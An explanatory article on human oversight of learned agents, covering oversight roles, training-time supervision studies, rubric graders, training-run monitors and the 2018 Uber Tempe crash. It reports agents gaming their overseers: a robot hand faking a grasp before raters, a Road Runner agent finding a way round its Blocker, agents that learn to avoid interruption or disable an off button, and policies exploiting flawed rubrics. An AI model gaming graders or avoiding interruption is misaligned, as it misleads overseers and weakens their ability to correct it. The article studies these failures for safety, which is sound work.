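# Human oversight of autonomous AI systems: who watches a learned agent in training and in deployment

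## What a human overseer is and when one can act

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. This working definition, from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), covers stepping in while the system runs, reversing a faulty decision, and adjusting the system to improve later results.

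Oversight is harder when the system is a learned agent, meaning one that acts through tools, software or a vehicle and whose behaviour comes from training. Because no programmer wrote rules for what it will do, nobody can check its conduct by reading them. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but somebody has to deal with the result once an agent has sent a payment or steered a car into another lane.

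### Overseer, user, operator, developer

An overseer is a person whose task is to notice when a system goes wrong and who has the power to correct or stop it. An operator is an overseer who looks after one particular system while it runs, such as a safety driver in a test car. The user is the person the system works for, and the developer is the company that builds and trains it. A program that reads an agent's actions and alerts people to suspicious ones is an automated monitor, not an overseer, even when it does much of the same work.

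The user and the overseer of an AI system can be strangers. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mental-health chatbot, where the patient is the user and oversight staff follow the conversation to look for danger, such as talk of suicide.

A more everyday example is the agent that handles part of the work of paying invoices in Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the amounts and dates, matches the sender to a known vendor, proposes an account for each line and drafts a purchase invoice. The invoice stays a draft until a person approves it, and adding a new vendor also needs approval.

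In a three-person firm, the owner may be the user, overseer and operator, because she receives the agent's drafts, checks them and follows its progress on her screen. In a larger firm, the finance department is the user and an accounts clerk checks the drafts. An IT administrator there can disable the agent for the whole company, but he is not an overseer unless someone has asked him to look for errors. The supplier waiting for payment has none of these roles, though a mistake may cost it more than anyone else. Microsoft, the developer, runs automated quality checks on all processed invoices, and its staff can open a customer's stored prompts and responses only to deal with a support request.

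*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents blur the line between user and overseer when they ask their users for permission. The two roles conflict because a user wants the job finished, while an overseer has to be willing to delay it. For example, a clerk whose boss counts the invoices she clears has a reason not to check them too closely. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in hiring, where one manager must both invite the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings.

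### Does the action wait for a person?

The main oversight arrangements differ in the role a person plays in each action. If the action waits for a person's approval, there is a human in the loop. If the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it, there is a human on the loop. If nobody watches the running system and people learn of the action afterwards, there is no operator, which many writers call "out of the loop". Even then, people may answer the system's requests or read its records later.

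Suppose a firm lets an invoice agent send the money itself. With a human in the loop, a payment of 4,000 euros sits in a queue until the clerk releases it. With a human on the loop, the agent schedules the payment for five o'clock, and the clerk, who has the list open, can cancel it before then. With no operator, the agent pays overnight and the clerk finds the payment on the bank statement the next morning.

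The three-way division became well known through the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by whether they fire only on a human command, fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them, or fire without any human input. It also classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Similarly, if the clerk goes home at four, the firm has no operator for the five o'clock payment, even though she is nominally on the loop.

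Mitchell and colleagues trace the term "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; to weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and to machine learning, where people label data or give feedback from which a model learns. In the machine learning sense, a person can be "in the loop" of a system that nobody watches while it runs.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux distinguish human roles by their causal part in a process. As *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises their taxonomy, a person in the loop is constitutive because the process yields no output without them. A person on the loop is corrective because the process would run anyway, and the person can prevent, modify or override its output. Baum and Laux reserve oversight in the normative sense for the corrective role. This restriction fits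 a clerk who clicks "approve" all day as a step in production, but approval belongs under oversight too, because she can also refuse a forged invoice, which is an overseer's work. Baum and Laux also count periodic review as a form of on-the-loop oversight, which they call asynchronous. By the waiting test, a system under periodic review alone has no operator, because the person arrives after the action.

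*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, and as liable to become rubber-stamping when the volume is high. On-the-loop control is faster but depends on vigilance, which fades. The same work adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and so notices harm to an individual late. It also calls approval of each action impossible for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. A person cannot approve every small step, but a designer can choose which steps need approval, so the same system can have a person in the loop for some actions and nobody watching others. Microsoft's agent reads, matches and classifies without approval, but stops for it before creating a vendor or turning a draft into a purchase invoice. Users can halt a task at any point and later review a timeline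 of every step.

### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they were building remote-controlled arms and vehicles for undersea work. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody knew how to build a fully autonomous robot to replace them. The engineers' compromise was supervisory control. A machine with its own sensors and computer runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person at a distance monitors it, reprograms it now and then, and takes over by hand if necessary. For example, an operator could order a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, watch the computer do it, and pull the control stick to take back control.

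Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their review of the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scale runs from the person making the decisions to the computer doing the whole job and deciding whether to tell anyone. The waiting test appears almost word for word in the middle of the scale. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, at level six it gives the person time to stop it, and at level seven it acts and then reports. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the development of such scales from there through later research on human factors to the SAE levels of driving automation, which regulators and carmakers use, and then to levels for AI agents.

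Supervisory control also created an unusual job, in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", according to the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983). Automation complacency, the decline in a person's watchfulness over a system that rarely fails, develops in these conditions.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a more capable agent need not be more autonomous. They treat autonomy as a design decision and define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (They use "operator" differently from the way it is used above, to mean a user who directs all the work with the agent's help.) Their example keeps the model, tools and request the same while the user's role changes. The request is for a report on generative AI's economic impact in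 the United States. When the user is a consultant, the agent asks for comments on its plan and asks which literature to pursue. When the user is an approver, it shows the plan only for information and interrupts the user for things such as a password or a final confirmation. When the user is an observer, it writes the whole report, and the user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

If Feng and colleagues are right, and the example is hard to dispute, an agent has no operator because somebody decided it shouldn't have one. They concede that at the observer level the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think that level could be justified when the agent works in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world, or when the material is so complex that a person's interventions would add errors.

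### Training, evaluation and deployment

What an overseer can change depends on when they act. Ditz and colleagues note that "human oversight" usually refers to people who watch a system at run time, although people also matter in designing the system and inspecting its failures. This usage leaves out the stage when people have the most influence.

During training, people shape an agent's behaviour by rating or correcting its outputs, or by writing the program that scores them. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly scored behaviour more likely. A batch of ratings can change what the agent does for every later user. But the raters judge only what comes up in training, so they won't see, for example, an invoice that the agent handles at a firm two years later.

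During evaluation, people test the agent and decide whether to release it. Microsoft tested its invoice agent on hundreds of scenarios, compared its extractions and account suggestions with those of human reviewers, and fed it malicious invoices and instructions meant to get around its safety measures. A tester who finds that an agent accepts forged invoices can hold it back, limit what it may do, or return it for more training, but the test itself does not make the agent better at spotting forgeries.

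Deployment is real use, including use inside the developer's own company before any customer has the system. At this stage, an overseer can usually change one action or stop the system altogether. When the clerk rejects a draft, she directly affects only that draft. The agent's later suggestions draw on her firm's past accounting decisions, so a correction may have some effect on the next invoice from the same vendor, but Microsoft states that it does not train AI models on customers' company data. If she wants the agent itself to change, she can press the thumbs-down button, though this may not lead to a change.

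Good supervision at one stage therefore cannot replace supervision at the next. Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why tests before release are not enough for agents in particular. Developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every way it might fail. Tests of behaviour over many steps also cost far more than tests of single answers, and more than most organisations that deploy agents can afford. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people must judge an agent's operations while it runs, but warn that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

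### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues ask what would make human oversight reliable. They take its purpose to be chiefly the reduction of risk. A person can be counted on to avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if the person can carry out that action, knows about both the risk and the action, and wants to take it. From this they derive four conditions, and they call an overseer effective if and only if all four hold.

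Causal power is the power to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". The clerk has it if her refusal keeps the money in the account. She lacks it if she can only watch, or if her options are what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a "cancel" button for a payment the bank has already carried out.

Epistemic access means that the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The clerk must be able to tell that an invoice is suspect and know what to do about it. The agent's side panel helps by displaying its progress and its reasons for matching a vendor, but even plausible reasons don't show that the goods arrived, so she also needs the delivery note. People who see a system's answer first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so she may do better to read the invoice before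 looking at the agent's suggestion.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as overseers' ability to "decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and then follow through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. Their example is monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewing dozens of routine invoices in an afternoon has much the same effect. Ditz and colleagues add coercion, since an overseer acting under threat is no longer the one deciding.

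The last requirement is that the overseer have "intentions that are fitting for their role". A clerk whose cousin owns one of the suppliers may fail this requirement, but a clerk can also fail it without committing fraud. If the firm demands a written report for every rejection, she may let doubtful drafts through to avoid the paperwork.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. Suppose a firm names the clerk as the responsible person but gives her only ten seconds per invoice. On their account, she lacks the knowledge that responsibility requires, so she would take the blame for errors without being morally responsible for them.

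The list rests on conceptual argument, not experiments. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. They find the research mixed on whether real people can meet the conditions. Operators have caught errors by automated systems in some studies and missed them in others. They also acknowledge an awkwardness in the whole idea, since companies often build these systems to outdo fallible human experts and then put the same experts in charge of catching the systems' mistakes.

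### Questions for any case

Applying these conditions to any learned agent means asking who watches it, whether that person is there while it runs, what they see, and what they can stop. They may see the events themselves, the agent's account of them, or an alert from an automated monitor. Stopping a single action, stopping the whole system, and stopping the release of the next version are very different powers. Laws that require an overseer define the role in their own ways, but the same facts determine whether the person in it can do anything.

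Whether overseers can act depends on how quickly they must respond and how many systems or decisions each person covers. An option that exists for a split second gives nobody causal power. Microsoft's agent accepts up to 100 emails a day with up to ten attachments each. If the clerk spends two minutes on each invoice, 100 emails with one invoice each take her three hours and twenty minutes. With ten invoices each, they take more than thirty-three hours, so the drafts will either wait or go through unread.

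## Human supervision during training: three studies

A person who supervises an agent's training can stop when the training ends, because by then their judgements have shaped its parameters. Whether to have someone oversee the finished agent, such as a clerk who checks its invoices, is a separate decision, and that person has to keep checking for as long as the agent runs.

Much of this supervision takes place in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The score an agent gets for an action is called a reward, and the rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. In 2016 and 2017, researchers studied how a person could supervise this process by comparing samples of behaviour, blocking dangerous actions, or interrupting the agent. They worked with video games, simulated robots and mathematical proofs. Developers have since handed much of the scoring to automatic graders, though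 people still do versions of all three jobs.

### Comparing clips of behaviour

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. To reward a robot for either, a programmer would need a formula over its sensor readings, and a simple formula may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Having a person score every action is impractical because agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a small number of human judgements to train a second neural network, the reward model, which scored everything the agent did.

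The method is a loop. The agent acts, the reward model predicts a reward for each step, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward. Meanwhile, the software shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says they can't tell. The software discards the "can't tell" answers and fits the reward model to the rest. The policy then trains on the revised rewards, its behaviour changes, and the person gets new clips to compare.

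Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The researchers told them to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clip. Before rating an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. For the simulated robots, the researchers chose the goal and told the contractors what counted as better, for instance that the centre of the robot should move to the right.

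To learn from a comparison, the reward model has to predict it. The software adds up the predicted rewards for all the steps in each clip. If the total is *a* for clip A and *b* for clip B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here exp(a) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. Suppose that clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the predicted probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. If the person picks A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picks B, the penalty is about 1.31, and training moves the model's parameters further, so that clips like B score higher. Only the difference between the totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random a tenth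 of the time, which lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71.

The comparisons took little human time. The researchers used 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. At three to five seconds per comparison, each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed, and the agent never learned to clear the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons they made themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

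Christiano and colleagues report that people saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or about half a percent. Christiano and colleagues give about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version. The reward model alone scored everything people didn't see, so its errors shaped the policy unless a later comparison exposed them.

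An experiment with Pong shows why the person had to keep comparing clips until the end of training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. A rater still comparing clips could have marked these rallies down, but the early clips didn't include any because the agent could not yet play them.

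Staying until the end does not help a rater who cannot see what is happening. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot hand, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters had the power to correct the hand, since their answers determined its reward, but they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because a fake grasp and a real one looked alike from a single camera angle. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. The fix was simple, but it depended on someone noticing the problem. A long piece of software or legal reasoning is much harder to check than a flat picture of a hand.

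After training, the policy can take in observations and return actions without the reward model or the stored comparisons. The contractor's preferences still affect everything it does, but the contractor can't see what it is doing or stop it. A developer could keep sampling clips after release, but would have to arrange and pay for that separately.

### Blocking actions before they happen

A rater who compares clips sees each action only after the agent has taken it. The delay is harmless when a simulated robot falls over, but not when a car hits a pedestrian. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this problem worse, because an agent learns that an action is bad by trying it, or a similar one, and receiving a low reward.

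In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a human in the loop in the strictest sense, between the agent and its environment. At each step the person saw the state of the game and the agent's proposed action, then either let the action through or replaced it with a safe one, in which case the agent also received a penalty. They aimed to prevent every catastrophe, which they defined as an action the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. An agent learning to drive could therefore be allowed to drive slowly but not to hit someone.

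Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a catastrophe, so the researchers declared some outcomes to be catastrophic:

- In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

A person can prevent all of these disasters at the last moment. The study left out disasters such as losing a point in Pong, where the mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier and blocking an action at the last second would not help.

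Two of the researchers oversaw the agent themselves for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, while software recorded each decision to block or allow an action. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. They set its threshold so that it would err on the side of blocking safe actions rather than allowing catastrophic ones. After that, the Blocker replaced the human overseer, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

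Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker overseeing them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000, short of the goal of zero.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed when the agent found a way around it. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by going on to the second, which it had not mastered. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker's training data presumably contained nothing like that position. The death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with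 no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

The person's judgement had been good enough in this case, but the copy of it was the weak part because it covered only situations that had come up in a few hours, while the agent went on searching for millions of frames.

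Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the agent itself could learn to avoid catastrophes, so that the Blocker could also be removed. They gave agents a very large penalty for each catastrophe but did not block any actions. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced the cause to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it continues to learn. After avoiding the forbidden zone for a long time, the agent forgot how bad it was and had to relearn this by entering it again.

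The agent that trained behind the Blocker still attempted a forbidden move about once in a hundred episodes of Pong. The attempts disappeared only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its top-rated action. The released agent doesn't need the person who made the original decisions, but if it keeps learning, the developer may need to release the Blocker with it. An agent with fixed parameters may be safe alone, though the evidence for that comes from one simple game.

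#### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated how much human time their scheme would need elsewhere. The time *C* depends on how long a person takes to judge one observation (*t*), how many observations pass for each catastrophe the agent attempts (*ρ*), and how many examples of catastrophes the classifier needs (*N*):

C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each frame (*t*), saw one catastrophe per 166 frames (*ρ*) and needed to see 120 catastrophes (*N*), for a total of a little over four hours. The ratio was low because an untrained agent makes mistakes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, *ρ* rose to around 100,000. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of nonstop supervision. In Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall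 from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

This means a well-behaved agent takes more human time to supervise than a clumsy one, since the overseer watches more uneventful footage for each useful example. Saunders and colleagues proposed ways to reduce that time, such as having the agent seek out catastrophes early or calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. They add that a program deciding when to call the person must never miss a new kind of danger, which is nearly as hard as the original task.

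In most current systems, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a human operator still monitors the robot during training, decides when to step in and supplies the right movement. One such system, HIL-SERL, stores the operator's corrections and trains on them. *UniIntervene++* gives all three jobs to a second learned agent and keeps human takeover as a backstop. The second agent resembles the Blocker but keeps learning alongside the robot, whereas the Blocker learned from a fixed set of decisions.

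### Interruptions that the agent should not learn from

Saunders and colleagues penalized the agent each time it was blocked so that it would learn from the block. But people sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to its conduct. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep such interruptions from distorting what an agent learns.

Their example is a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying earns more because the designers want the robot to do that. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the robot earns nothing for the trip.

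Suppose the robot does one job a day and cannot tell in advance whether it will rain. Without interruptions, going outside earns 1 and sorting earns 0.6, so it should go outside. With interruptions, going outside earns 1 on half the days and 0 on the others, an average of 0.5. Sorting now looks better, and a robot that learns from these results will stay inside on dry days too, even though the person only meant to keep it out of the rain.

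A robot could also recover the lost reward by preventing the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong worry more broadly that an agent which expects reward from a sequence of actions may learn to disable the button that stops it. They give a small mathematical case in which an agent gets more reward by avoiding interruption. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The agent can expect a total reward of 2 if it uses a second location, which is the only place where a person can interrupt it. If a person does so at least half the time, the total drops to at most 1.75. The agent gets 1.8 by never going there, so it will stay away if it takes interruptions into account.

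Orseau and Armstrong's proposed solution begins by having the agent's software treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, as if the robot had decided to turn back, rather than as an event in the outside world. Whether this removes the bias depends on the learning algorithm.

They compared two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every step, both move the old estimate part of the way towards a new target:

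Q-learning: target = reward + γ × (value of the best action available next)

Sarsa: target = reward + γ × (value of the action actually taken next)

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. We can apply both rules, with γ = 0.9, to the robot's decision to go outside, which earns no reward in itself. Once outside, the robot can carry a box for a reward of 1 or turn back for a reward of 0.

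On a dry day, both algorithms compute a target of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On a rainy day, the person makes the robot turn back. Q-learning still uses the best available action, carrying a box, and gets 0.9. Sarsa uses the action the robot took and gets 0. Over many days, Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 and Sarsa values it at 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

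Q-learning can ignore the interruptions because it is off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the best policy even while the agent follows another one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, interruptions included. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe Sarsa, a slightly modified version that computes its target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

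*Safely Interruptible Agents* defines an agent as safely interruptible if it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet this definition under certain conditions, but ordinary Sarsa does not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presents the result as a new approach to corrigibility, in which an agent does not resist correction by its makers.

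The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so the person cannot interrupt it every time from the start. A robot that never got to carry a box would never learn the value of carrying one. The guarantee covers only the agent's long-run behavior, and the agent may behave badly before then. The guarantee also assumes that the designers wrote a correct reward function, which Christiano and colleagues thought too difficult for many tasks.

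Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether their result for Q-learning extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of choosing actions from a table of values. Christiano and colleagues used policy-search methods, as do many developers of language models today, so the proof gives little assurance about a current coding agent. Even where the proof applies, the operator of a released agent still has to decide whether anyone will be there to press the button.

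### Automatic graders in current training

Christiano and colleagues' method was carried over from games to chatbots with its formula unchanged. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, both from 2022, trained a reward model on pairs of answers that people had compared, and used the model's score as the reward.

Since then, developers have removed people from more of the scoring. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes two replacements for human feedback. One is feedback from another AI model, which makes the comparisons contractors used to make. The other is an automatic check, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model in 2025. For example, a program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. No person has to look at the answer, though somebody had to choose the problem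 and write the solution or the tests.

Automatic checks work only where a program can recognise success. No program can do this for medical advice, so developers increasingly have a grader apply a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular question. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the graders in OpenAI's training as language models that read a transcript and produce a score, which feeds into the reward.

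Suppose the question is how much medicine to give a child with a fever. A rubric might give 5 points for stating the correct dose, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that states the correct dose and avoids jargon but doesn't explain when to see a doctor earns 7 out of 10.

In many systems a model also writes the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science from a reference answer, then used the criteria to train smaller models without human annotation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the model writing the criteria that an agent should not be able to game them through keyword stuffing or length.

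The grader may also have been trained on other models' scores. For *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), researchers had several leading models score the same answers and trained a smaller grader on the median score for each criterion. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes similar training for the grader of an agent that searches for material and writes research reports. The grader was trained on a strong model's example scores and explanations, then supplied most of the agent's reward. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, by contrast, was trained to imitate a person's decisions.

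Cost explains much of the change. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on about 320 questions, with an average of 7.44 criteria each. Over 50 training steps, the model produced roughly 12,800 answers, which required about 95,000 verdicts on single criteria. The grader cost about $12. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost $36 at the US minimum wage. A person who took four seconds per verdict, as their contractors did, would need more than a hundred hours to grade the *Autorubric* run, and judging a page of medical advice takes longer than four seconds.

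An agent can learn to satisfy a grader without doing the task, as with the raters who watched the robot hand. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists common faults in machine-written rubrics: they leave out things that matter, count the same quality twice under different names, and sometimes reward the opposite of what people prefer. An agent that trains against such a rubric for thousands of steps has many chances to find these faults, and its scores can rise while its answers get worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses this problem by having a model merge lists of 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broader ones.

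### What people still do

People now spend less time scoring answers and more time deciding how models should score them. In the *Autorubric* experiment, a model applied criteria that experts had curated. There is some evidence that this is a good use of scarce expertise. *Step-DeepResearch* reports that how well a grader's scores agree with those of human experts often depends more on the quality of the rubric than on the ability of the grader.

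Human comparisons are also still used, but one step further from the agent. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) starts from pairs of reports that people have compared, much as the contractors compared clips in 2017, and uses these comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics. The model earns a reward when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. The rubric then scores new reports that no person has read.

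Experts also write the criteria used to test models after training. *Rubricon* (2026) trained the same model twice, each time on machine-written rubrics from a different source, then scored both versions on medical questions from HealthBench, using physician-written criteria that had played no part in the training. The version trained on *Rubricon*'s own rubrics did better at every point tested. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses physicians' criteria as a check in the same way. This check helps guard against an agent that has merely learned to please its grader, but the protection is only partial, because in *Rubricon* a model still decides whether each answer meets the physicians' criteria.

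Other people inspect the training itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises guidelines for frontier training runs that OpenAI published in September 2026. The guidelines recommend that both AI agents and human reviewers check the training data, and that developers adjust graders to penalise attempts to cheat. They also recommend hiding an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, from the graders. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, the agent may learn to leave out its real reasons, and people who check the reasoning for signs of trouble will then miss them.

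OpenAI discovered that it had mistakenly given graders access to the chain of thought in some of its recent training runs. According to a review of the incident, Anthropic had accidentally done the same in 8% of the training episodes for several of its models. An automated search found OpenAI's error, and people at OpenAI and Redwood then examined whether it had done damage. They were auditing the graders, which nobody had checked closely enough to prevent the error.

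People can also stop a whole run. Automated monitors now watch OpenAI's training runs in which models use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These powers are broader than a contractor's, but the people who hold them see only the incidents a monitor flags or the evidence a document presents. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover later use of the model by OpenAI's staff or customers.

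## The safety driver in Uber's test car, Tempe 2018

The people who monitor a training run mostly learn of trouble from an alert, whereas a safety driver in a test car can see the road and brake. On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver of a Volvo SUV driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with Uber's software. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Herzberg's death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

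The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign fault or legal liability. Its investigators had the car's sensor data, video of Vasquez's face and records from her phone, so they could compare what the software did with where she was looking.

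### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the left, at a place without a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
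| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to an unknown object, standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes it to a vehicle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will drive along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
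| 2.6 | Changes the classification to a bicycle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will ride along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes it to an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes it to a bicycle in the car's path, registers an emergency and suppresses braking | Still looking down |
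| about 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because Vasquez is steering | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted where an object was going from the object's past positions and a likely goal, such as following a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or bicycle normally would. Its designers had not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

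Software of this kind relies on machine learning, but people at Uber had chosen the rules for emergencies. They defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency the software withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber worried that the car would otherwise brake violently for hazards that did not exist.

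The car covered about 60 feet during that second, and no alert sounded. Afterwards, the software would brake up to its limit if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Vasquez therefore got her first warning a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The safety driver could have acted earlier if she had been watching the road. The car was coming out of a curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, and the NTSB accepts that even an attentive driver might have missed her then. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight, 243 feet from the point of impact, and Herzberg was entering the next lane. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Allowing for uncertainty about when a driver would have noticed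 Herzberg, the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond.

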